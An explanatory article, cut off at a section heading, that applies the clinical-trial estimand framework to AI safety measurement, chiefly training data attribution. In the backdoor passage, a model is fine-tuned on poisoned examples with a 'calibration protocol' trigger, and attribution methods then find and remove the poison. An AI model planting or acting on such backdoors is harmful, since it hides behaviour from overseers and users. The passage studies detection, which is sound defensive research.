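# Estimands for AI safety measurements

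## What is an estimand, and why do clinical trials fix it first?

An estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want a study to estimate, stated before they choose a method for estimating it. The idea is old in statistics, but drug companies seldom spelled out their estimands until a 2019 international guideline called for it.

AI safety researchers have the same need. They try to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, disable parts of a model to see what those parts do, test models for dangerous conduct, and run trials of people working with and without AI assistance. Each resulting number is an answer to a question of the form "what would have happened if", and it is easy to lose track of which question. Medical researchers have debated this problem for longer and have well-developed terminology for it.

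The terms estimand, estimator and estimate have different meanings. Suppose a town council wants to know the average height of the town's adults. The estimand is the mean height of every adult who lives there on 1 January. The estimator is the procedure for calculating a number from data, in this case averaging the heights of 200 adult residents picked at random. The estimate is the resulting number, such as 171.3 cm. An estimate from 200 people will differ a little from the true mean, and a larger sample will usually reduce the error. But if the council measures people at the basketball club, no sample size will fix the problem, because the procedure estimates the average height of a different group. This is a specification mismatch, in which two methods disagree because they measure different quantities, even if neither has any approximation error.

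Most estimands in medicine are about causes, and causes involve counterfactuals. A patient takes a drug and recovers. Whether the drug helped depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had one stated thing been different: here, had she taken a placebo. Nobody can observe both. Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome on the drug (1 if she recovers, 0 if she does not) and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome on placebo. The average effect of the drug is then

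E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over all the patients in question. Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, define trial estimands in this way, and the notation has the advantage that it mentions no data and no method.

Randomisation makes the drug and placebo groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so researchers can use the placebo group's results to estimate how the drug group would have done on placebo. It doesn't guarantee that smaller groups formed later, when some patients quit and others carry on, are also alike.

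### What the 2019 guideline was for

During a trial, some patients stop taking the assigned drug because it makes them ill. Others get worse and take a rescue medicine, a second treatment that doctors keep ready for patients who are not improving, and some patients die. These are intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and either change what the outcome means or leave no outcome to measure. For example, if a patient on placebo recovers after taking a rescue medicine, it is not obvious that her recovery should count in favour of placebo.

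*Incorporating and interpreting regulatory guidance on estimands in diabetes clinical trials* (Aroda, Saugstrup and colleagues) recounts that for years trial protocols named the patients, the outcome and the summary statistic, but left the handling of intercurrent events to the statistical analysis. The choice of statistical method therefore determined which question the trial answered. In a 2008 draft guideline, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a method called last observation carried forward. If a patient leaves in week 10 of a 26-week trial, the statistician copies her week-10 value into week 26. This assumes that a patient who was doing well when she left would have gone on doing well. A 2010 National Research Council report, commissioned by the FDA, advised against using the method as the main analysis without a scientific justification.

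The intention-to-treat principle, an older safeguard, requires researchers to follow every patient to the end of the trial and analyse them in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they went on to take. But Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* that many analyses published under that name stopped following patients once an intercurrent event occurred. Some of the standard models then estimated the effect treatment would have if such events never happened, without anyone saying so. Two trials could therefore both report an "intention-to-treat" result but estimate different effects.

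The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on common technical rules, adopted its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* on 20 November 2019. Under the addendum, usually called E9(R1) after the guideline it amends, researchers first state the trial's objective, then define the estimand, then choose an estimator to match it. Finally, they run a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the result depends on the estimator's assumptions while keeping the estimand the same. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of the same text, also says sponsors should check that they can estimate the quantity reliably before they commit to it, so some going back and forth is normal.

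The addendum also separates intercurrent events from missing data, which people had tended to lump together. When a patient switches drugs, which is an intercurrent event, researchers have to decide how the question they are asking accounts for the switch. If nobody took the patient's final blood test, the question is unchanged, but they have less data to answer it with. Whether an absent measurement counts as missing data depends on the estimand. If a patient quits the drug and has no blood test afterward, that test is missing data when the question is how patients fare once they start the drug, but irrelevant when the question is how they would have fared had they stayed on it.

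### Five attributes

A complete estimand has five parts. Take a trial of a new drug for some painful condition, with a rescue medicine available to anyone who is not improving:

- The treatment: the new drug daily for twelve weeks, against a placebo.
- The population: adults with the condition who meet the entry criteria.
- The variable: whether the patient has recovered by week twelve.
- The handling of intercurrent events: what to do about patients who take the rescue medicine.
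- The population-level summary: the difference between the two groups in the percentage who recover.

Readers disagree on whether an estimand has four attributes or five, because the guideline's text lists four and treats intercurrent events partly through them. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) list points that the guideline leaves unclear, and ask ICH to say whether an intercurrent event still needs separate mention once it appears in another attribute. For example, if the treatment is "the new drug plus a background medicine, dosed as required", then a change in the background dose is part of the treatment and no longer an intercurrent event.

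Adoption has also been uneven. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* accompanies the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. It describes the five attributes but reports that a proposal to include estimands in the guideline itself did not reach consensus.

### One trial, several answers

The fourth item on the list does most of the damage when researchers leave it out. Suppose the trial has 100 patients in each arm, with these results:

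| | Drug arm | Placebo arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on assigned treatment alone | 60, of whom 42 recovered | 40, of whom 12 recovered |
| Took rescue medicine | 40, of whom 28 recovered | 60, of whom 42 recovered |
| All patients | 100, of whom 70 recovered | 100, of whom 54 recovered |

The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each turns the table into an answer to a different question.

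Under the treatment policy strategy, every recovery counts, whatever the patient took during the trial. The drug arm has 70 recoveries and the placebo arm has 54, so the effect is +16 percentage points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a treatment whether or not the patient uses it. A health service can use it to predict what will happen if doctors start prescribing the drug while the rescue medicine remains available. The effect is modest largely because 70% of the people who took the rescue medicine recovered, in both arms.

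The composite strategy changes the variable by counting the need for rescue as a failure, so success means recovering without it. The same patient data now give 42 successes against 12, or +30 points.

A hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened had there been no rescue medicine. The table cannot answer this alone, because 100 of the 200 patients took it. Somebody has to suppose how those patients would have done without it. Say they would have recovered at a fraction r of the rate of the patients in their own arm who stayed on treatment alone. Those rates were 70% on the drug and 30% on placebo, so the drug arm would have had 42 + 28r recoveries and the placebo arm 12 + 18r. The effect is

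(42 + 28r) − (12 + 18r) = 30 + 10r points.

If r is one half, the effect is +35. That value seems reasonable if people who need rescue are sicker than people who do not, but it is a guess that the trial's data cannot check. The value of r could also differ between the arms. If rescue users on the drug would never have recovered without rescue, while those on placebo would have recovered at the same rate as other placebo patients, the effect falls to +12. If those assumptions are reversed, it rises to +58.

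The wording of the scenario also matters. The FDA text warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. Patients who do not need the medication are presumably better off than patients who need it and cannot get it, so the two readings call for different values of r.

Comparing only the people who stayed on their assigned treatment does not reliably isolate the drug's effect, because the coin toss did not decide who stayed. The comparison is 42 of 60 on the drug against 12 of 40 on placebo, or 70% against 30%, an apparent effect of +40 points. But the 40 people who managed on placebo alone may well have had milder disease to begin with than the 60 who managed on the drug, since the drug presumably kept some harder cases from needing rescue. The hypothetical calculation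 also gives +40 points when r = 1, which assumes that patients who needed rescue would have done just as well without it as patients who never needed it.

The principal stratum strategy is an attempt to preserve the intuition behind that comparison. It restricts the population to a type of patient, such as those who would manage without rescue medicine on either treatment. This group is well defined, but nobody can list its members, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Suppose that anyone who can manage on placebo could also manage on the drug. Then the group makes up 40% of patients, and 30% of its members recover on placebo. In the drug arm, its 40 members are mixed in with 20 others who needed the drug to avoid rescue. Those 20 could account for between 2 and 20 of the 42 recoveries, which leaves between 22 and 40 for the group of interest. Its recovery rate on the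 drug is therefore between 55% and 100%, and the effect is between +25 and +70 points. Narrowing these ranges requires further assumptions.

Finally, the while-on-treatment strategy uses outcomes only up to the intercurrent event. It suits repeated measurements, such as symptom scores in terminally ill patients before they die. Here, if nobody recovers before taking the rescue medicine, every rescue user counts as not having recovered, and the result is +30 points. The composite strategy gives the same result for a different reason, but the two would differ if the trial had scored pain every week.

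Chance does not explain the spread. With 100 patients per arm, the +16 has a standard error of about 7 points. With 100,000 per arm and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, but the gap between +16 and +40 would not change.

In real trials the gap is usually smaller, but still large enough to matter. *PIONEER 1* (2019), a 26-week trial of oral semaglutide in 703 people with type 2 diabetes, was among the first diabetes trials to specify two estimands. The outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The first estimand was the effect regardless of whether patients stopped treatment or took rescue medicine, and by this measure the 14 mg dose lowered HbA1c by 1.1 percentage points more than placebo did. The second was the effect if everyone had stayed on treatment and nobody had taken rescue medicine, and here the difference was 1.4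 points. The reason for the gap is much the same as in the invented trial. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.7% of placebo patients took additional glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest dose.

For body weight on the 7 mg dose, the two estimates were nearly identical, a loss of 0.9 kg and of 1.0 kg relative to placebo, but Aroda and colleagues report p-values of 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Only the second is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers used a different statistical model for each estimand, so the change of estimand may not fully explain the difference in p-values.

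### The quarrel over events after randomisation

The five strategies are not equally safe to use. In *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), seven statisticians of whom three work at the FDA, argue that the addendum has encouraged bad practice. They object to analyses that discard data because of something that happened after randomisation. In their experience, drug companies propose hypothetical, principal stratum and while-on-treatment strategies for the main analysis of large trials, and these often lose the comparability that randomisation provided.

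They offer a thought experiment in which three quarters of the patients are vigorous, one quarter are frail, and no test at the outset can tell them apart. The drug does nothing for the vigorous patients and harms the frail ones, who promptly stop taking it. An analysis restricted to time on treatment then compares a drug arm made up mostly of vigorous patients with a placebo arm that contains both kinds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of vigorous patients and 20% of frail patients recover on placebo. Then 65% of the placebo arm recovers, compared with 80% of the patients still taking the drug, so the drug appears to raise recovery by 15 percentage points even though its only effect is harm.

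Something like this selection occurs in practice. In EXSCEL, a large trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had roughly five to ten times the rate of major cardiovascular events in the following 30 days as patients who continued. Patients' reasons for stopping can also differ between arms.

Fleming and colleagues therefore want a treatment policy strategy for patients who quit the drug or take rescue medicine, and a composite strategy for death and other plainly bad outcomes. They would not count quitting as a failure, because patients may keep benefiting after they stop, and because a drug could then score well merely by being easier to keep taking. They allow exceptions, such as dropping follow-up data from Ukrainian sites after February 2022, because the war had nothing to do with which treatment a patient received and doctors want to know how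 the drug works in peacetime.

In *Commentary on Fleming et al* (2025), Keene, Wright and Fletcher reply from the industry side (two work for drug companies and the third consults for them). They mainly object that treatment policy measures the effect of assigning a drug rather than the effect of taking it. If a patient gives up on a useless drug and recovers on another, treatment policy counts that recovery in favor of the useless drug. In the invented trial, 28 of the drug arm's 70 recoveries came after rescue medicine. They also deny that treatment policy avoids strong assumptions, because patients who quit a drug often leave the trial as well, and the statistician must then guess how they fared on care elsewhere. Keene, Wright and Fletcher say that counting how many people stopped in each arm would expose the problem with the frail patients, which is true if readers look at the count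 as well as the headline effect.

Treatment policy can also fail to give decision-makers the comparison they need. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues describe cancer trials in which control patients may switch to the experimental drug once their disease progresses. A health service deciding whether to buy the drug wants to compare outcomes with and without it, but some of the control group has received it. Public bodies disagree about whether to depart from treatment policy. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care opposes doing so except for events such as death, while the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which covers England and Wales, accepts that it can be useful.

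By 2026 the dispute had extended to what journals should print. Troxel and colleagues proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the main text of a trial report should include only treatment policy results, with other estimates in the supplement. Keene and colleagues objected that this could move the result of a trial's primary analysis to the supplement, even if the European regulator had agreed to that analysis in advance.

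Much of this disagreement is about which question a trial's main result should answer. Keene's side has a good case there, because a patient who intends to take the drug as prescribed has a legitimate interest in something other than +16. But the evidence for the two answers is not equally strong, even if both are called estimands. When researchers manage to follow everyone, +16 comes from counting patients in groups that randomization made comparable, whereas +35 also depends on the researchers' choice of r. Poor follow-up narrows this difference, which is a reason to follow patients properly.

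### The target trial

In October 2026, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that researchers do not need the addendum's list of strategies because an older approach, the target trial framework, covers the same ground with less confusion. In this framework, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, even if they cannot run it and must use existing medical records instead. The protocol states who is eligible, which treatment strategies are compared, how participants are assigned to them, what the outcome is, when follow-up starts and ends, and which causal contrast is of interest.

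The treatment strategies matter most. "Take semaglutide" is too vague. A usable strategy is to start at a given dose, adjust it every three months according to stated clinical factors, and stop or switch in the event of serious side effects or lack of benefit. A patient who stops because of a serious side effect has then followed the strategy, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. Under the addendum, researchers consider events such as stopping before they have specified the strategy. Hernán and colleagues think this order is backwards, because researchers can't tell whether stopping is a deviation until they know what the patient was supposed to do.

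Two causal contrasts are enough for most purposes. One is the effect of assignment. The other is the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had followed their assigned strategy. People often confuse it with the effect among those who did follow their strategy, and that confusion produced the +40 in the invented trial. If the trial's strategies are "drug, with rescue if needed" and "placebo, with rescue if needed", patients who used rescue were still following their strategy, so both contrasts equal +16 as long as nobody deviated in other ways. If the strategies forbid rescue, half the patients deviated, and estimating the per-protocol effect requires adjusting for whatever made them different from the rest.

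On this view, some of the addendum's strategies are not estimands. The "while on treatment" strategy specifies which data to use, so it is an estimator. Working backwards from it to an estimand usually gives something like the effect of taking the drug continuously regardless of side effects, on the implausible assumption that patients who stopped the drug and those who stayed on it would have had the same outcomes. Principal strata do define a quantity, but for a group whose members doctors cannot identify, so no feasible trial could enrol them.

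Defenders of the addendum had already answered parts of this criticism. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) presents the two traditions as complementary. Keene and colleagues argue that "adherence" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean taking the assigned drug, following a wider treatment plan or complying with the trial's procedures, and that listing intercurrent events removes the ambiguity. But the addendum's supporters also concede part of the criticism. Fletcher and colleagues, two of whom also signed the reply to Fleming, list points that the guideline leaves unclear. One is that it calls an intercurrent event irrelevant under the treatment policy strategy, then in the next paragraph calls it part of the treatments being compared. They ask ICH to redefine the strategy by the clinical question it addresses instead of by how it uses data.

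Hernán's group seems right about the while-on-treatment strategy. Whether they are also right that the target trial subsumes the addendum depends on what the estimand is for. They favour interventions a doctor could carry out and patients a doctor could identify, which suits decisions about medicines. But a scientist studying how something works may have good reason to ask about an intervention that no clinic would perform.

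### The vocabulary of training

That is often the case with AI models. The unit receiving the treatment may be a training run, which researchers can restart from the beginning, as a doctor cannot do with a patient.

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. The model makes predictions about examples, such as passages of text, and a loss measures how bad the predictions are. With parameters θ and training examples z₁ to zₙ, the usual target is the average loss:

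L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, since using all of them would take too long. The starting parameters are also random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed gives a different run on the same data.

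How much this matters depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss can be shaped like a bowl, where any sensible training method reaches the same lowest point. A neural network's loss is non-convex and has many minima, so where a training run ends up depends on its starting point and the order of the training examples. "The model we would have had without this example" may therefore describe many models.

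Developers end most large training runs before the loss reaches a minimum, a practice called early stopping, because further steps cost money and can make the model worse on new data. This is awkward for influence functions, which are formulas that estimate how a trained model would respond to a small change in one example's weight. Their standard derivation assumes that the model is exactly at a minimum.

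## What can it mean to ask what a training example did?

Training data attribution is the attempt to measure how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, to trace a harmful answer to the documents behind it, and to work out what somebody's data was worth. Their many methods often rank the same examples in very different orders. The usual explanation is approximation error. Retraining a model without each example in turn takes too much compute, so most methods only approximate the result.

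Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement has a different source. On their account, "the effect of this example" has no value until somebody fixes three things:

- The behaviour, B: a number that one can calculate from the model, such as its loss on a particular question.
- The intervention: what happens to the example, such as deleting it or giving it extra weight.
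- The training process: how the changed data leads to a counterfactual model, such as retraining from scratch or taking one more step from the existing parameters.

The influence of the example is then

I = E[B(counterfactual model) − B(actual model)]

where E averages over anything random in training or testing. A positive value means that the intervention raises B. If deleting an example gives a negative value, the example was supporting the behaviour. In the language of clinical trials, B is the variable, while the intervention and the process together define the treatments under comparison.

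The wording needs care here, as it does with "if the patient does not take additional medication". Deleting an example could mean training on one fewer example, which also changes how the rest are grouped into batches. In one test, Dai and Gifford (2024, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*) instead kept the starting parameters and batches the same and replaced the deleted image with an all-black one. This isolates the example's effect better, but the counterfactual model has trained on a black image.

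### What the common methods estimate

Li and colleagues sort five families of methods by these choices. The "query" is the input on which the researcher measures the behaviour.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's score on the query | Add a term that rewards a higher score on the example | One training step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One training step |
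| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects added up over the training run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example very slightly more weight | Parameters settle into a nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Delete the example | Retraining |

Leave-one-out retraining is the easiest to understand. One trains the model again without the example and compares the two models. Doing this for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, and more if one averages out the randomness between runs (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

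Feature similarity is at the other extreme, since it involves no training at all. It takes the model's internal representations of the query and the example, φ(q) and φ(x), which are lists of numbers, and computes their inner product. It isn't obvious that there is any counterfactual here, but Li and colleagues construct one. Suppose the model's score on an input is w·φ(input), and only w can change. One training step that pushes up the score on the example changes w to w + ηφ(x), so the score on the query changes by exactly

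η φ(q)·φ(x)

which is the similarity times a constant. The example's label appears nowhere in this calculation. Feature similarity is therefore an exact answer to a question few people have, namely what would happen if we nudged up the score on this input whether or not its label was right.

Gradient similarity depends on the label because the imagined gradient step reduces the model's loss on the labelled example. To a first approximation, the step changes the behaviour B by −η∇B·∇ℓ, where η is the step size and ℓ is the loss on the example. TracIn, a trajectory method, sums such products over several checkpoints saved during training.

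### Mismatch without approximation

If the rankings disagreed only because of approximation error, they would agree once everyone computed their quantities exactly. Li and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 20,000 training images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The classifier's loss has a single lowest point, so they could compute the counterfactual models to high precision. They changed one component of the specification at a time.

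They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

| Component changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
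| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Process | One step and settling into the minimum | 0.043 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, and the soft margin takes all the wrong answers into account. An example can affect the correct answer's logit without affecting the margin, or the reverse. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3 and the only wrong answer has a logit of 1. Deleting example A lowers both logits by 1, so the margin stays at 2. Deleting example B raises only the wrong answer's logit by 1, so the margin falls to 1 while the correct answer's logit doesn't change. With two possible answers, the loss depends only on the margin, so deleting B changes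 the loss and deleting A does not.

The soft margin and the loss give identical rankings for any single query because each is a fixed function of the other. The rankings can differ when researchers add up effects over many queries.

The τ of 0.043 matters most in practice because both processes behind it are standard choices. Gradient similarity assumes a single step, while influence functions assume that the parameters settle, and the two rankings were nearly unrelated on this dataset. More computing power would not make them agree, just as more patients would not remove the difference between +16 and +40 in the invented drug trial.

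This is specification mismatch. Approximation error is the gap between an estimate and the quantity it was supposed to estimate. Li and colleagues measured that separately, for example by comparing the first-order formula for a training step with the actual result of the step. As the step got larger, agreement fell for the loss but stayed high for the logit, because the logit is linear in this model's parameters.

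Whether a gap counts as approximation error depends on what the researcher set out to estimate. The difference between the effect of slightly reweighting an example and the effect of deleting it is approximation error if she used reweighting as a shortcut to estimate deletion, but not if she wanted to know the effect of reweighting itself. The distinction therefore helps only researchers who state their target first. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from the approximation as a major methodological lesson of recent work in the field.

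Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. The results for behaviour and process were similar, but the τ between deletion and reweighting was now about zero. At one setting, the two agreed on the sign of the effect for only 5% of examples, whereas unrelated effects would agree for about half. A plausible reason is that the network had not reached a minimum, so further optimisation moved it the same way whichever example was involved. If so, that comparison mostly reflects unfinished training.

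### The number that stands in for the behaviour

People usually care about a behaviour, such as whether the model gives dangerous advice. Most attribution methods need a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so researchers substitute a behaviour surrogate, such as a loss, a logit or a margin. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) describes influence measures as typically agnostic to this choice, meaning that researchers can use whichever number they like. But the choice can greatly affect the result.

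In one test, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained an image classifier on the full set, then ranked the images by how much they seemed to harm predictions on 5,000 clean ones. They scored each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every mislabelled image comes first and about 0.2 for a random order. Replacing the loss with the logit of the correct class raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602, but lowered that of LiSSA, a way of approximating influence functions, from 0.535 to 0.421. LiSSA did best with the hard margin, at 0.587. Two similarity methods scored 0.216 and 0.197, which is about chance, as expected for scores that ignore the label.

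These figures measure how useful a ranking is for finding bad labels, not how closely TracIn or LiSSA approximated its own counterfactual. A very accurate estimate of a quantity that doesn't help find bad labels would score badly. The researchers could see which surrogate worked best because they had corrupted the labels themselves. Somebody cleaning a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong, but she could corrupt a few on purpose and check which surrogate finds them.

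They also removed the 10% of images that each method ranked as most harmful and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.06 points when it used the loss. These sizes are imprecise. Removing 1% of the images at random lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, while removing 10% at random lowered it by only 1.67, so something other than the missing images was changing accuracy by about a point.

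The choice of surrogate matters for language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with worked explanations. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation taken from a different question. With the answer's logit or margin as the surrogate, the methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94. With the loss on the explanation, they scored 0.11 to 0.13, close to chance. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response is a poor guide to wrong answers because it averages the few words of the answer with a much longer explanation.

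The experiment closest to a safety problem used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In 500 training examples, the prompt had a particular heading and a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note under a different heading, with the right answer. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 80.9% of the questions meant to trigger it. TracIn identified the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.481 when computed from the loss on the response and 0.872 when computed from the answer's logit. The researchers then removed the 500 examples that the logit version ranked highest, 10% of the data, and retrained. Attack success fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the 500 poisoned examples. This is good evidence that the selected examples caused the backdoor, because the researchers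 actually trained the counterfactual model.

The pattern held on two other models, though less strongly on Llama-3.1-8B. There, using the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.115 to 0.464, but plain feature similarity did better, at 0.626. A more serious limit is that the researchers knew the trigger. When they used questions without it, or scored the correct answer instead of the harmful one, no surrogate on Qwen3-8B got above 0.309. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor triggered cannot specify the behaviour she needs to trace.

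### One example or all of its copies

In one removal run, the researchers deleted the 500 examples that gradient similarity ranked highest, using the answer's logit. These included about 110 of the 500 poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time, almost as often as before. Deleting a single poisoned example would presumably have no measurable effect, even though the poisoned examples together caused the whole backdoor.

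Suppose a training set contains five copies of a fact, and the model answers a question about it correctly if it has trained on at least one copy. Let B be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Deleting any single copy leaves B at 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but deleting all five changes B to 0. This is the extreme case of a pattern Hammoudeh and Lowd report, in which related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

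One response is to average over many possible training sets. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, propose a measure called Data Shapley, after a method from game theory for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S. The value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other examples and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Equivalently, add the examples one at a time in a random order, credit each with the improvement when it arrives, and average over all orders. Among the five copies only the first to arrive gets any credit, so each is worth 1/5.

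Ghorbani and Zou defend the formula as fair. They say an example that never changes performance should get a value of zero, interchangeable examples should get equal values, and if two performance measures are added together, an example's values for them should be added too. Leave-one-out satisfies all three conditions as they state them, although they say it violates them. It fails a further condition from the original game theory, that the shares add up to the whole reward. For example, the leave-one-out effects of the five copies sum to 0, but the reward to divide is 1.

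That makes Data Shapley attractive for paying people for their data. It is less suitable for asking whether a particular model would have misbehaved without a particular document, because it weights all training set sizes equally. Half of the weight goes to hypothetical models trained on less than half the data, where one more example usually makes a bigger difference.

*Datamodels* (2022) averages over subsets in a different way. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and recorded the margin on every test image. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin by adding up a weight for each training image in the subset. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true average margins.

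The weights depend on α, the fraction of the data in each subset. In the example of the five copies, a copy makes a difference only if the other four are absent. If each copy is present with probability α, its weight is (1 − α)⁴, ignoring the penalty that Ilyas and colleagues use to push small weights to zero. The weight is 0.66 when the subsets contain a tenth of the data, 0.06 when they contain half, and 0.0001 when they contain nine tenths. Its average over all values of α from 0 to 1, counted equally, is 1/5, which is the Data Shapley value.

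Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, nearly all of them contain plenty of similar photographs, so no single photograph gets much weight even though their total effect is large. Small subsets sometimes contain none of these photographs, and the datamodel then spreads the group's effect over its members. The right α varies with the question, because large subsets work better for an unusual image that depends on two or three training examples, which small subsets rarely contain.

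Datamodels can also predict the effect of deleting a chosen group from the full dataset, by adding up the weights of its members. With the five copies and α at one half, the sum is 0.31, well short of the true effect of 1. The predictions did better on real images. Their correlation with the actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs, although a high correlation does not guarantee that the predictions are the right size. Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find groups whose removal would make the classifier get a test image wrong. For about half of the images they tested, it was enough to remove roughly 200 to 250 well-chosen training images, or around 0.4% to 0.5% of the dataset.

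### Near-duplicates and privacy

Real datasets contain many near-copies, and overlooking them can lead to the wrong conclusion about privacy. A common measure of memorisation is how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that example. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this measure on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records, added five slightly different versions of each of 100 more, and trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the collection.

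The unique records had an average effect on themselves of 1.410, compared with 0.495 for the records with near-copies, so by this standard measure the models had memorised the unique records more. But when the researchers gave the models the questions, the models' answers were much closer to the originals for the records with near-copies. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.363 for these records and 0.070 for the unique ones. Anyone using the standard measure to decide which records were at risk would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

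Training on random halves of the data probably understates the problem. With four other versions, each included half the time, about one model in 16 is trained on none of them, and those models show what a version contributes alone. If the other versions were always included, the measured effect would presumably be even smaller.

The right unit of training data depends on who is asking. A person who wants a model to forget her address needs to know the effect of removing every document that contains it, while an engineer checking one suspicious label may want to know the effect of that label alone. Deng and colleagues list work on units ranging from single tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, to whole domains of training data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from each of 22 British health centres as a single unit and found that Nottingham's data made predictions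 of colon cancer worse.

### Why single effects shrink

Even without copies, an example usually matters less as the dataset grows, because its weight in the average loss is 1/n. If a model simply predicts the mean of its n training numbers, deleting a number x moves the prediction by (mean − x)/(n − 1). With a mean of 50 and an x of 60, the prediction falls by 1 when n is 11 and by 0.00001 when n is about a million. An example can still matter in a large dataset if no other example contains the same information, as with a password that appears once.

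Dai and Gifford measured how much an image generator's output changes when one source, such as an image or an artist, is removed from its training data. They built 23 ensembles, most of them with 22 member models, and trained each member on about half of the data. They divided the data so that they could switch off every member trained on a given source without losing any other source completely. Then they generated the picture again from the same random noise, using the remaining members. On average, the largest change from removing any one source shrank as the training set grew. With the larger sets, removing a training image that closely resembled the generated one sometimes made no visible difference.

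They also trained an ensemble to draw black-and-white digits, with the training data divided into 190 sources of roughly 300 digits each. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one source left every pixel unchanged. They removed a source by switching off ensemble members rather than by retraining. Switching off members may change a digit in ways unrelated to the missing source, so it is more striking that these 14 did not change.

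Dai and Gifford call such pictures unattributable and suggest that they might fall outside existing copyright standards, since the model did not need access to any particular work to produce them. That inference needs care because a model can do without any single work and still depend on a group of them, as it did with the five copies. Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time, so their results don't show how much the pictures depended on several sources together.

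## What do influence functions estimate when training stops early?

Leave-one-out retraining has a clear meaning, but it takes a training run for every example. Influence functions are the best-known shortcut, and they need only the trained model and its data. They come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual observations can change a result, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. For some simple models, influence functions estimate what retraining without an example would do. People usually describe them this way, but the description is mostly wrong for a neural network that stopped training early. Since 2022, researchers have worked out in some detail what influence functions estimate in that case.

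### Where the formula comes from

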